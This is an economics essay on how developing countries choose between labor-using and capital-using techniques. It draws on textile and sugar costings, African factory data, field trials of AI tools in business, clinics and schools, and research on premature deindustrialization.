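Sen (1967), in a paper for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, began with a rule for discarding techniques. A technique is inefficient if another makes the same output with less of one input and no more of any other. Suppose a handloom shed needs ten weavers and $1,000 of equipment to make as much cloth as two people make on an $800 power loom. The shed uses more of both inputs, so it costs more at any wage, even zero. If the power loom costs $1,500, neither technique is inefficient, and the choice depends on how the country values labor and equipment. Sen compared the rule to a qualifying round because it eliminates some techniques without choosing among the rest.

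In *Technological Development and Employment*, the economist James Tobin (1972) showed how much can depend on the capital side of this rule. He assumed that a country saves a fixed share of its income, whichever technique it uses, so more output this year means more investment next year. In the example below, a country has $600,000 to invest and can choose a traditional technique or one of two modern ones.

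| Technique | Equipment per $100,000 of yearly output | Workers per $100,000 of yearly output | Output from $600,000 | Jobs from $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | $200,000 | 50 | $300,000 | 150 |
| Modern, using more capital | $300,000 | 20 | $200,000 | 40 |
| Modern, using less capital | $150,000 | 20 | $400,000 | 80 |

If the modern technique needs more capital per unit of output than the traditional one, investing in the traditional technique yields both more jobs and more output, so creating jobs does not conflict with growth. Tobin concluded that a country in this position should invest in the traditional technique until everyone has work, then divide its investment between the two techniques to keep everyone employed while it modernizes. If the modern technique needs less capital per unit of output, investing in the traditional one creates more jobs but less output. Tobin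 found that such a country may never reach both full employment and full modernization on its own savings. Foreign aid could make both possible, but the country would then face a trade-off between using the aid for jobs and using it for growth.

Most modern factory machinery saves labor but requires more capital. Rented AI often saves both, because a firm that replaces clerks with a foreign AI service also needs fewer desks and computers. The old finding that a country could have both jobs and growth may therefore hold for looms but not for office software.

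### Pricing the alternatives

Pickett (1985), in *The Choice of Industrial Techniques in Developing Countries*, reviewed costings of whole factories for the Commonwealth Secretariat. The method first splits a process into stages. Making plain cotton cloth takes eleven stages, from opening the bales to weaving. Some choices limit others; for example, one type of spinning machine needs its own type of drawing frame. Allowing for such links, Pickett counted six ways to open and clean the cotton, fifteen to get from drawing to wound yarn, three to prepare the threads for the loom and eight to weave, which multiply to 2,160 possible mills. Similar arithmetic for common bricks gives at least 1,800 possible brickworks.

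Most of these mills are hypothetical combinations of machines that engineers have seen working separately. Pickett considered them feasible because old equipment stays useful long after faster equipment appears. The air-jet loom, for example, weaves twice as fast as an automatic loom but wastes more cloth.

A long list of techniques is of little use if most of them lose money. One study that Pickett reports therefore estimated the costs of mills making 28 million yards of cloth a year, over 20 years at 10 percent interest, for four wage levels.

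| Wage level | Capital for the cheapest mill | Jobs in the cheapest mill | Capital per job | Jobs in the most labor-intensive mill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $19.3 million | 240 | $80,400 | 754 |
| Latin America, Hong Kong | $22.1 million | 392 | $56,400 | 860 |
| Ghana and similar countries | $18.5 million | 872 | $21,200 | 1,769 |
| Poorest countries | $13.4 million | 3,004 | $4,500 | 3,499 |

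In the poorest countries, the cheapest mill employed more than twelve times as many people as the cheapest mill in Britain and cost about 30 percent less to build. Choosing the most automated mill instead would have required 80 percent more capital, created half as many jobs, and cost about $5.6 million more over the mill's life. The most labor-intensive mill cost about $2.8 million more than the cheapest. Pickett's table shows a loss for this mill, but the costs listed beside that figure imply a profit of about $2.6 million.

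The cheapest mill in a poor country also needed 428 skilled workers, compared with 66 in Britain. A technique that uses a lot of unskilled labor can therefore also use a lot of scarce skilled labor. Comparing only workers and machines would not show this.

Iron founding gave a similar result with a smaller range. At prices typical of the Indian subcontinent, a large foundry that molded its castings by hand employed 281 people and earned £18.22 million over its life, while one with mechanized molding employed 206 and earned £18.35 million. The 75 extra jobs therefore cost £1,760 each in lost earnings, spread over 20 years. In small and medium foundries, hand molding was usually more profitable.

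A study of sugar factories in Ghana found nine techniques. Three of them show how the trade-off changes along the range.

| Technique | Jobs | Total capital (million cedis) | Lifetime profit (million cedis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capital-intensive | 1,030 | 8.1 | 32.8 |
| Moderately labor-using | 1,409 | 6.9 | 32.6 |
| Most labor-using by capital per worker | 2,118 | 5.5 | 14.5 |

The moderate technique employed 37 percent more people than the most capital-intensive one, used 14 percent less capital and reduced profit by less than 1 percent. Toward the more labor-intensive end of the range, profit fell by more than half. Pickett explains that the first loss was small because capital and labor together usually make up well under half of a factory's lifetime costs, and raw materials account for most of the rest. Large changes in the number of workers can therefore leave profit almost unchanged.

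Like the two-technique example in Dobb's argument, these costings also have the weakness of assuming that managers run every mill equally well and that buyers pay the same price for each mill's cloth. A badly run mill with 3,000 workers would probably lose more than one with 240.

### Where hand methods waste capital too

Pickett also compared a modern mill with hand-operated factories and what he called intermediate factories, which used improved versions of traditional Indian equipment. He gave the cost of a yard of cloth at full wages and at half wages. The fourth column extends his arithmetic to a wage of zero.

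| Factory | Cost per yard, full wages | Cost per yard, half wages | Cost per yard if labor were free | Jobs in making 28 million yards a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern mill | $3.58 | $3.12 | $2.66 | 3,024 |
| Intermediate factories | $5.02 | $3.83 | $2.64 | 11,357 |
| Hand-operated factories | $11.41 | $7.25 | $3.09 | 47,488 |

Production in hand-operated factories would cost 16 percent more per yard than in the modern mill even if labor were free. These factories therefore use more non-labor inputs overall, and no shadow wage can justify them. The intermediate factories cost two cents less than the modern mill when labor is free, so they barely pass the same test. At any realistic wage, they cost more than the mill unless village workers earn less than about 40 percent of what the mill pays.

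A government might accept the extra cost to create more jobs. At full wages, each additional job in the intermediate factories cost $4,838. If the mill paid full wages and the village factories paid half, each additional job cost $840. Pickett thought the first figure too high for a country with an average income of about $100 a year, and recommended more research on the traditional processes. Atkinson and Stiglitz's point about local progress suggests the same remedy, since engineers had spent decades improving the mill and very little time on the alternatives.

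Simple equipment can waste capital because machines are only part of the capital a factory needs. Stocks of raw material, half-finished goods and finished goods often make up one-third to two-thirds of the total. Suppose a village spinner has a $20 wheel but takes two months to turn $60 of cotton into yarn and sell it. The spinner has $80 tied up, while a mill that turned its cotton over in a week would need much less stock for each pound of yarn. Slow hand production can also cause more breakage and need more floor space.

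Indian textiles show that a labor-using technique can survive at one stage of production and disappear at another. Hand spinning had practically died out by the First World War. Gandhi promoted it, and the government subsidized it after independence, but it remained insignificant despite supporters' hopes for new wheels with several spindles, such as the Ambar Charkha. Handweaving survived, and around 1980 it still used perhaps a quarter of the country's yarn. Desai, in *Technology and Market Structure Under Government Regulation*, attributes the difference to the motion a machine has to copy. Spinning twists fibers, and an engine can easily turn a spindle. Weaving throws a shuttle from side to side, which wastes power and is much harder to speed up, so machines have a smaller advantage over handweavers than over hand spinners.

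Indian mills also used more labor without any new invention by running more shifts. Between 1950 and 1965, the share of spindles working a third shift rose from 25 to 65 percent, and average use of the industry's spindles rose from 62 to 79 percent of capacity, so each machine did about 27 percent more spinning. The third shift employed fewer people per machine, because workers were harder to find at night and mills accepted thinner staffing. In 1960 each worker looked after 79 spindles on the first shift and 117 on the third. Extra shifts still created jobs while saving capital, until the supply of cotton failed to keep up.

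The best-known attempt to rank Indian techniques was the weaving debate of the 1950s, in which K. N. Raj, Sen and others compared three ways to weave cloth that differed in how mechanized they were. Raj argued that the return on a firm's capital misstated the benefit to society. He wanted to count the dole paid to displaced weavers, and the housing and services that a new industrial site needs, as costs of the mechanized technique. In their survey of Indian economics, Bhagwati and Chakravarty point out that economists who applied these ideas ignored differences in the quality of the cloth, which mattered for exports. These economists also counted the surplus from weaving but left out the surplus from making the yarn.

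The second error can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, for each 100 of cloth, handlooms leave a surplus of 40 and their yarn supplier earns a surplus of 5, while power looms leave 30 and their yarn supplier earns 20. A planner who counts only the weaving surplus ranks handlooms ahead, 40 to 30, but including the yarn suppliers' surplus puts power looms ahead, 50 to 45.

Rice milling in Java shows that an intermediate technique can still put many people out of work. In the early 1970s, the economist Peter Timmer compared four milling, drying and storage facilities that American aid officials and the Indonesian government were considering. His comparison favored small mills over large modern plants with bulk storage. But small mechanical hullers also replaced hand pounding, which had given paid work to many poor village women.

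### Capital-hungry factories in Tanzania and Ethiopia

The costings of the 1970s and 1980s listed techniques that a factory could use. Two newer sets of records show what factories in poor countries have actually used. In *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle*, Diao, Ellis, McMillan and Rodrik (2024) followed more than 3,500 manufacturing firms in Tanzania from 2008 to 2016 and more than 9,000 in Ethiopia from 1996 to 2017. All had at least ten workers when first surveyed.

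They compared capital per worker with that in Czech manufacturing. Incomes in the Czech Republic are about 15 to 30 times higher, depending on the country and the measure.

| Firms | Tanzania (Czech manufacturing = 100) | Ethiopia (Czech manufacturing = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All firms in the survey | 43 | 20 |
| Small firms, 10–49 workers | 31 | 15 |
| Large firms, 50 or more workers | 45 | 22 |
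| Large firms, most capital-intensive tenth | 242 | 81 |
| Large firms, least capital-intensive tenth | 12 | 8 |
| Large firms that entered from 2010 | 59 | 24 |
| Older large firms | 33 | 18 |

In each economy as a whole, capital per worker was far lower, at about 4 percent of the Czech level in one country and 11 percent in the other. (The two figures are swapped between the paper's text and its table. The text's version, with Tanzania at 11 percent, fits the other figures better.) Factories were therefore several times more capital-intensive than the rest of the economy. The most capital-intensive tenth of large firms produced about a quarter of manufacturing output and employed less than a tenth of its workers. Exporters used about as much capital per worker as the average firm, though they might have been expected to rely on cheap labor.

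Large Tanzanian firms raised output per worker by about 8 percent a year but barely added any jobs. A firm whose productivity grew at that rate would have to double its sales in nine years to keep the same number of workers. Firms with fewer than 50 workers had no clear productivity gain, but their employment grew by 8.6 percent a year, mainly because new firms opened.

In Ethiopia, output per worker grew by about 4 percent a year in firms with more than ten workers, regardless of their size. Employment grew by 2 percent a year in the small firms and a little over 1 percent in the large ones. The contrast with Tanzania nearly disappears when the smallest workshops are included. In mechanized workshops with fewer than ten workers, employment grew by about 17 percent a year while output per worker did not grow, though both estimates are rough. The Ethiopian survey missed many firms in the country's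 new industrial parks, but adding them hardly changed the results.

Diao and colleagues rejected the usual explanations as the main cause of weak hiring. Firms opened at least as often as in Vietnam, which is evidence against a hostile business climate. Mid-sized firms were not missing, which is evidence against a credit shortage that keeps small firms from growing. Wages were only about 13 percent of value added in Tanzania and 11 percent in Ethiopia, against nearly 40 percent in Czech manufacturing. A 10 percent wage cut would have saved a Tanzanian firm only about 1.3 percent of its value added.

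The wage evidence does not settle why firms choose labor-saving machines, because a firm that already owns them will have a small wage bill. A small wage bill shows that wages are not holding back hiring now, but the firm might have bought the machines because it expected wages to rise or strikes to stop production.

Diao and colleagues prefer an explanation based on world prices. Suppose a shirt sells for $5 and a Tanzanian factory can make it for $4.50 with many workers or $4.80 with few, so it chooses the labor-using technique. Then engineers in rich countries improve the automated technique, and the world price falls to $4. Even with Tanzania's expensive capital and skilled staff, the automated technique now costs $3.90 a shirt, while the labor-using one still costs $4.50. The factory has to automate or close. If it automates, it will struggle to expand, because each extra machine needs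 electricity, technicians and credit, which are scarce in the country. Small firms that sell to neighbors face less foreign competition, so they can keep the old technique and go on hiring at low productivity.

The data are consistent with the argument but do not prove it. The textile costings priced techniques that firms rejected, but here the authors measured only those that firms adopted, so their figures would not show an overlooked labor-using technique. They also tested whether large firms hire less where their industry uses more capital per worker. In Ethiopia, 10 percent more capital per worker was associated with about 0.7 percent fewer jobs in large firms (the paper's text misstates the estimate as 7 percent for a 1 percent increase). The same increase was associated with about 0.6 percent fewer jobs in Tanzania and about 3 percent fewer in Vietnam. Vietnam had the strongest link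 and by far the best record of creating factory jobs, so capital intensity alone cannot explain what held the African firms back.

Vietnam's advantage came partly from its choice of product. Sewing garments takes much less equipment per worker than spinning and weaving fabric, and Vietnam moved a large part of its textile workforce into garments, while Tanzania and Ethiopia kept a larger share in fabric. A country that cannot find a labor-using way to make cloth can still buy the cloth and sew it. But this option is narrowing, as large foreign garment makers that entered Vietnam after 2014 had four to five times as much capital per worker as earlier ones.

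The evidence therefore supports a usable range of factory techniques around 1980, excluding hand methods, and suggests that the range has since shrunk for goods that compete on world markets. Among large Tanzanian firms, the least capital-intensive tenth had about a twentieth as much capital per worker as the most capital-intensive tenth. That gap partly reflects different products, but it also means that some large firms were still surviving with simple equipment. The textile costings would have to be repeated with the machines on sale today to establish whether other firms could follow their example or whether they are holdovers from an earlier period.

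### Advice for shopkeepers

The best-known trial of AI assistance for small firms took place in Kenya and used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) worked with 640 small business owners for five months. They gave a random group an AI mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide.

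On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing better than most at the start gained roughly 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been doing worse lost roughly 8 to 10 percent. If one shop earned $200 a month and another $80, a 15 percent gain for the first and an 8 percent loss for the second would widen the gap between them from $120 to about $156.

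Both groups used the mentor, so the most likely explanation is that they acted on its advice differently. A chatbot tends to suggest that a struggling shop cut its prices and advertise more, which costs money and may not suit that shop. A capable owner ignores the generic suggestions and acts on the useful ones. Owners therefore needed the skill that the mentor was supposed to supply, much as the labor-using cotton mill needed 428 skilled workers.

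Newer models probably give better advice than GPT-4 did, but that would help weak firms only if their owners' problem was the quality of the advice rather than difficulty choosing among suggestions. The trial is also weak evidence about employment, because a shop that earns 15 percent more may spend the money on stock or school fees instead of hiring.

### Second opinions in clinics

The strongest evidence that AI can make less specialized staff more accurate comes from Nairobi. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics, built a tool into its electronic records that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician decides whether to act on the warning. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors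 then judged a sample of the visits from the records.

Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. If the tool cost 10 cents a visit, preventing a diagnostic error would cost about $1.80. Patients did not report a clear difference. Of the patients the clinics later contacted, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a gap that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which supplied the model, carried out the study with Penda.

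A trial in Nigeria raises doubts about judging care from written records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless, Ravi and colleagues, 2025), health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each patient, then showed it to an AI model and could revise it. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and liked the advice. Doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who examined and treated the same patients found little or no improvement.

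Laboratory tests helped settle which doctors were right. The AI's advice led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anemia, and it did not significantly raise the number of these illnesses detected. Sen's rule excludes techniques that use more of an input, here tests, without yielding more output, here illnesses detected. The over-testing tool that the World Bank described in Nigeria is a more extreme case. If such a tool added a $3 test to half of all visits, a clinic with 20,000 visits a year would spend an extra $30,000 a year on tests, enough to pay several health workers.

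The Kenyan and Nigerian results differ partly because the tools worked differently. Penda's tool interrupted only when it detected a problem, and its developers had adapted it to Kenyan guidelines and the clinics' way of working. The Nigerian health workers asked for a general review of each plan. But the two studies also measured success differently, and the Nigerian doctors who read the notes were as impressed as the Kenyan ones. Until a study like Penda's also examines patients independently, the Kenyan figures are best read as showing fewer recorded mistakes, and only probably better health.

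### Tutors and forecasts

Trials in schools have produced larger gains at low cost. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson, Kozhakhmetova and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Ghana of Rori, a math tutor that works over WhatsApp on simple phones. The trial included about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. Pupils in some of the schools used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, on top of their ordinary lessons. Their math scores grew by 0.37 standard deviations more than those of pupils in the other schools, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The extra cost was about $5 a pupil. With only 11 schools, though, one unusually good or bad school could have changed the result.

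*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a shorter and more intensive program in Nigeria's Edo State. Secondary school students met after class twice a week for six weeks in 2024 and worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, while a teacher guided them. On a test that combined English with knowledge of AI and computers, they scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than students who were not offered the program. The gain in English alone was smaller. The program cost roughly $50 a student.

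Neither trial separates the effect of the software from that of the extra study time. The Nigerian students had 18 more hours of supervised study than the comparison group, and the Ghanaian pupils had about 30 more. Equally long sessions with a teacher and a textbook might also have improved learning, and a school choosing between the two methods would want to know by how much. The Nigerian program used more labor because it paid teachers for additional hours. The Ghanaian program cost a tenth as much and needed little more than someone to supervise the phones.

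*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful experiment for farmers, which covered 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India. Some villages received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival more than a month ahead. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who received good news spent more on seed, fertilizer and other inputs. The experiment predates current AI weather models and used a statistical forecast, so it shows the value of a good forecast regardless of how it is made.

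AI has since made such forecasts cheaper to produce and easier to distribute. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, based partly on AI models, to about 38 million farmers. Forecasts may be the clearest case of AI that complements labor, because farmers still have to prepare and plant their fields. But they can reduce demand for labor in a bad year. When farmers respond to a forecast of a late monsoon by planting less, as they did in Telangana, they avoid losing money on a failed crop but hire laborers for fewer days.

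### From better work to more work

All these trials compared people who had AI with people who did not. The textile costings made a harder comparison, of what each technique cost to make the same cloth. A comparable AI trial would include at least two more groups. One would be specialists without AI, such as doctors in a trial of clinical officers, and the other would be AI working alone. The results would show whether a worker with AI is one of the efficient techniques or only an improvement on the worst one.

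The lack of a comparison with AI alone matters most for routine office tasks and perhaps for tutoring. Suppose a human tutor with an AI assistant raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations for $50 a pupil, and the assistant alone raises them by 0.37 for $5. With $50,000, a ministry could offer the assisted tutor to 1,000 pupils or the assistant alone to 10,000. The assisted tutor passes Sen's test because it raises scores slightly more, but a government with little money would seldom choose it. The comparison matters less in a clinic, because AI alone cannot examine or treat the patient.

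None of the trials measured whether these gains lead to more jobs. Penda's clinicians saw roughly the same patients and made fewer mistakes, which improves the service without changing the number of clinicians. The AI tool would create jobs if it let less trained staff meet an unmet need, as in the X-ray example, and somebody paid them. Better school results may raise pupils' earnings as adults, but only if they find work that uses what they learned. Nobody will know for years whether the pupils in Ghana and Nigeria do.

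The evidence for a labor-using AI technique is best in primary care, where the work needs a person's hands and a cheap tool reduces recorded errors. The evidence from schools is promising, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the software itself. In the Kenyan trial of small shops, the technique worked only for the owners who needed it least. None of the trials took place in a factory, although the cheapest cotton mill for a poor country needed more than six times as many skilled workers as the British one. An AI assistant that helped loom mechanics or line supervisors learn faster could make that kind of mill practical again. Testing one would be a more direct way to find out whether AI can widen the choice of technique, which Eckaus thought had nearly disappeared.

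## Has the factory route to development narrowed?

A labor-using mill with an AI assistant would help a poor country most if factories could still employ large numbers of people. Lewis and Dobb assumed they could, because earlier industrializers had grown by moving farm workers into industry. Since about 1990, however, manufacturing's share of jobs in many developing countries has peaked at a lower level and a lower income than in the first countries to industrialize. Economists disagree about how far this premature deindustrialization has gone and whether labor-saving machinery or foreign competition caused it.

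### Why factories hired people with little schooling

For people who had left school early, factory jobs usually paid better than the alternatives. *Premature Deindustrialization through the Lens of Occupations* (Kunst 2019) compares workers in 12 countries who had not finished primary school. In each country's earliest survey, taken between 1960 and 1996, those in manufacturing earned on average about a third more than those in other industries. Factory jobs were also more regular. Across low-income countries, about two-thirds of machine operators were wage employees, compared with a third of people outside manufacturing.

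Factories could also grow without running out of customers, because they could export. If a town's shirt factory doubles its output per worker, it can sell the extra shirts abroad at the world price, so it has a reason to hire. If the town's barbers learn to cut hair twice as fast, residents won't want twice as many haircuts, so the price falls and some barbers have to find other work.

In *Towards a New Growth Model*, Rodrik (2026) adds that a country could build a few export industries long before it had good schools and institutions everywhere. He also argues that modern factories in poor countries tended to catch up with the most productive ones abroad, a claim that other economists now dispute.

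### A peak that comes sooner

The term "premature deindustrialization" seems to date from a 2006 paper by Sukti Dasgupta and Ajit Singh, but Dani Rodrik's statistics made it well known. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, used data on 42 countries from about 1950 to 2012. Manufacturing's share of jobs normally rises as a country gets richer and later falls, so a falling share proves little by itself. His equation allows for this:

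share = *a* + *b*₁ ln *y* + *b*₂ (ln *y*)² + *c*₁ ln *P* + *c*₂ (ln *P*)² + *d*

Here *y* is income per person and *P* is population. The squared income term lets the share rise and then fall as income grows. The constant *a* differs by country and captures lasting features such as geography. The term *d* differs by decade and measures how much lower the share is in that decade than it would have been before 1960 in the same country at the same income and population.

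After 2000, manufacturing's share of jobs was 11.7 percentage points lower than in a similar country in the 1950s. A country that would have had 20 percent of its workers in manufacturing in the 1950s would have had about 8 percent after 2000. Manufacturing's share of output, measured at constant prices, was only 3.5 points lower.

Rodrik then let the income curve differ before and after 1990. Manufacturing's peak share of jobs fell from 21.5 to 18.9 percent, and the income at which it peaked fell from $12,088 to $4,447 per person in 1990 dollars. Both incomes come from a grid with steps of about 22 percent, so they are approximate. The 2016 journal version gives about $11,000 and $4,300, still a fall of about 60 percent.

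Kunst repeated the exercise with household surveys and censuses from 125 countries. The income at the peak fell from $18,700 to $5,000 in 2011 dollars, but the peak stayed near 16 percent. The evidence that the peak now comes at a lower income is therefore stronger than the evidence that the peak has fallen.

The averages hide large regional differences. The table gives Rodrik's estimates for the years after 2000, in percentage points, compared with the period before 1960 (or the 1960s for Africa).

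| Region | Change in share of jobs | Change in share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | −9.6 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| Latin America | −13.1 | −10.1 |
| Asia | +0.4 (could be chance) | +4.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |

In countries where manufactures made up more than 75 percent of exports, manufacturing's share of jobs fell 8.9 percentage points and its share of output did not fall. In other countries, both shares fell about 12 points.

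### Machines at home or competition from abroad

Rodrik uses the difference between the two columns to separate the effects of technology from those of trade. His reasoning depends on the elasticity of substitution between goods and services.

A hypothetical country that does not trade has 40 workers making goods and 60 providing services, each producing one unit a year. Productivity in goods doubles, so goods become half as expensive relative to services. At an elasticity of 0.5, people buy about 41 percent more goods relative to services. Meeting this demand takes only 32 workers, and the other 68 provide services. Manufacturing's share of jobs falls from 40 to 32 percent, while its share of output at the original prices rises from 40 to 49 percent. If the elasticity were above one, people would buy enough additional goods for factory employment to rise.

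A small trading country faces a different problem, because it sells at a world price it cannot influence. Suppose a worker makes 100 shirts that sell for $1 each. If better methods raise output to 120 shirts, the worker brings in $120 and the factory hires more people. But if progress elsewhere cuts the price to 70 cents, the 120 shirts bring in only $84, and the factory shrinks even though it has become more efficient.

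| Cause | Share of jobs | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress in home factories, country does not trade, elasticity below one | Falls | Rises |
| Faster progress in home factories, small trading country | Rises | Rises |
| Lower world price of manufactures, small trading country | Falls | Falls |

In developed countries, jobs fell and output held up, which fits the first row. In Latin America and Africa, both fell, as in the third row. Rodrik concluded that labor-saving technology explains most of the loss of factory jobs in rich countries, and that trade probably played a larger part in poor ones.

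The test identifies how the shock reached a country but not what caused it. World prices fell partly because foreign factories automated and partly because China and other exporters greatly increased supply, and the model includes only the price, so it cannot separate the two causes. Trade policy also changed. Many Latin American industries had grown behind high tariffs in the 1950s and 1960s, so some of the jobs lost when governments opened their markets were in firms that could not have survived at world prices.

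### More factory workers in Asia and Africa

In *A manufacturing renaissance?* (2021), Kruse, Mensah and colleagues questioned whether the decline was continuing. They used a new database from the University of Groningen and the United Nations University that covers 51 countries from 1990 to 2018. It relies on censuses where possible, so it includes many informal workers whom business surveys miss. The table gives simple averages across countries, in percent.

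| Region | Share of jobs, 1990 | Share of jobs, 2010 | Share of jobs, 2018 | Share of output, 2010 | Share of output, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing Asia | 10.0 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 18.1 | 18.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Latin America | 14.1 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 17.1 | 15.4 |

After allowing for income and population, Kruse and colleagues estimated that manufacturing's share of jobs in Africa, excluding Mauritius, was 1.9 percentage points higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s. This increase would reverse more than half of the decline Rodrik had found.

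The African result depends heavily on the data. When Kruse and colleagues kept only the countries in Rodrik's sample, the gain shrank to 0.8 points and could have been due to chance. When they also used his older figures for jobs, income and population, the gain became a loss of 1.8 points. Countries that he did not cover, such as Burkina Faso, Cameroon and Mozambique, account for much of the gain.

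Even manufacturing employment is hard to measure. In Ethiopia, it grew by 2.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2013 according to labor force surveys, but by 10 to 15 percent a year according to industry and urban surveys from about the same time. Kruse and colleagues based their estimate mainly on the industry surveys.

Another finding makes the African recovery less encouraging. Kruse and colleagues separated registered firms from small workshops by subtracting the figures in official industrial surveys from the national totals. The table shows the percentage-point change between the 1990s and the 2010s in Africa, excluding Mauritius.

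| Firms | Share of all jobs | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | −0.4 | +2.2 |
| Small and unregistered | +1.1 | −2.1 |

The workshops hired people while their share of output fell, and the registered firms did the reverse. Similarly, in Tanzania and Ethiopia, large, capital-intensive firms raised productivity but barely hired. Across Africa, manufacturing productivity grew by about 0.1 percent a year in the 2010s. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, factory employment and productivity had risen together.

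Kruse and colleagues suggest that the workshops made cheap, lower-quality goods for local customers whose incomes were rising. Such a workshop can provide a living, but like a barbershop, it can grow only as fast as local spending.

### Which jobs disappeared

Kunst divided factory workers by occupation and found that the decline after 1990 came from machine operators, laborers and clerks. Operators' share of all jobs at the peak fell from 6.9 to 3.9 percent, and laborers' share fell from 3.4 to 1.6 percent. The share of skilled craft workers hardly changed.

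The missing jobs were therefore mostly unskilled but formal, the combination that had made factories valuable to farm workers. In low-income countries, only 38 percent of manufacturing craft workers were wage employees, compared with 67 percent of machine operators. A country that replaces lost operator jobs with jobs for tailors and carpenters can keep the same share of people in manufacturing but have fewer secure jobs.

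Kunst attributes the losses to computer-controlled machinery, because operators and clerks do routine work that such machines can take over. The evidence only partly fits this explanation, since craft workers score higher than operators on the usual index of routine work, yet their share did not fall after 1990. Kunst replies that earlier machines had already been replacing them for decades. The early data are also limited, with only 112 of the 925 surveys dating from 1990 or before.

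Low-income countries avoided the early decline in manufacturing's share of jobs. Below an income of about $9,000 in 2011 dollars, that share was, if anything, higher after 1990 than before. The countries with the largest gains in operator, laborer and clerical jobs included Cambodia, Vietnam and Ethiopia. Kunst thinks production technology has been converging across the world, so a poor country can move from workshops to garment factories while a middle-income country moves straight to machinery that needs few operators.

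These results are compatible. A poor country can still add manufacturing jobs, as much of Asia did up to 2018, but this growth now tends to stop at a lower income level. In Africa, most of the growth has been in small workshops, and in middle-income countries, formal jobs for unskilled workers have become scarcer.

### Do poor countries' factories catch up?

How much a country loses if the factory route narrows depends on what is special about manufacturing. In 2013 Rodrik found that factories in poor countries were catching up in productivity with those in rich ones, regardless of their countries' institutions or education levels. Economists call this unconditional convergence. His main estimate was that the gap closed by 2.9 percent a year. On that evidence, workers who moved into factories joined the part of the economy most likely to reach rich-country productivity.

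Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026), in *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*, tested this with the Groningen data for 68 countries from 1990 to 2018. They found no catching up in manufacturing, but a little in agriculture and in market services, which include shops, transport, finance and business services. The table applies the estimates to an example country that starts at 10 percent of the leading country's productivity.

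| Estimate | Yearly rate | Productivity after 28 years, as a percentage of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, Rodrik's 2013 estimate | 2.9% | 36 |
| Whole economy, 1990–2018 | 0.76% | 16 |
| Market services, 1990–2018 | 0.59% | 14 |
| Agriculture, 1990–2018 | 0.36% | 12 |
| Manufacturing, 1990–2018 | 0.15% (could be chance) | 11 |

Herrendorf and colleagues trace the disagreement to the industrial surveys Rodrik used, which leave out small and unregistered firms. Registered firms may also leave informal workers out of their answers. If a factory produces $300,000 a year with 100 workers but reports only 80 of them, its measured productivity is $3,750 per worker. If it later reports only 60, the figure rises to $5,000, even though output and employment have not changed. In 30 mostly developing countries, the surveys covered less than half of manufacturing workers in more than 40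 percent of cases. When Herrendorf and colleagues dropped the countries where coverage had fallen most, Rodrik's result was no longer statistically significant.

Kruse and colleagues' split between registered firms and workshops has the same problem because it uses the same kind of survey. If registered factories report fewer of their informal workers, the subtraction counts the missing people as workshop employees. Some of the apparent growth in workshop employment may therefore have taken place in factories. But the rise in Africa's total manufacturing employment does not depend on this split.

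Herrendorf and colleagues also studied 31 poor countries and found no link between growth in output per worker and the share of people in manufacturing in 1990. If their results hold, premature deindustrialization does less harm than economists had feared, because a worker who leaves farming for services gains about as much as one who enters a factory. The least educated may gain less, since the figures for market services cover banks and consultancies as well as market stalls.

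### Differences between industries

An average for all manufacturing also combines industries with very different prospects. Tregenna and Andreoni found in *Deindustrialisation reconsidered* that some branches do not follow the usual rise and fall as countries get richer, and that even industries at a similar technological level differ widely. A country could therefore lose manufacturing jobs overall while one of its industries was growing.

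Escaith (2026), in *Trade, global outsourcing and (de)industrialisation, 1995−2019*, studied 76 countries and found that the relative decline in industrial jobs and output was uneven across regions. Escaith also examined outsourcing, which can move jobs from manufacturing to services in the statistics even when the work stays the same. For example, 100 jobs move this way if a factory hires a contractor to do the work of its 100 cleaners, guards and drivers. Escaith concluded that outsourcing changed the mix of industrial jobs and output but did not stop their relative decline.

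Recent work that Escaith reviews gives little reason to expect returning factories to hire many people. A 2025 study of Germany found that the production moving back there or to nearby countries was mostly high- and medium-technology. Poor countries may keep the simplest stages of production, but Escaith warns that world demand for manufactured goods is growing slowly compared with productivity. If so, more factory jobs in one country may mean fewer in another.

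### Rodrik's turn to services

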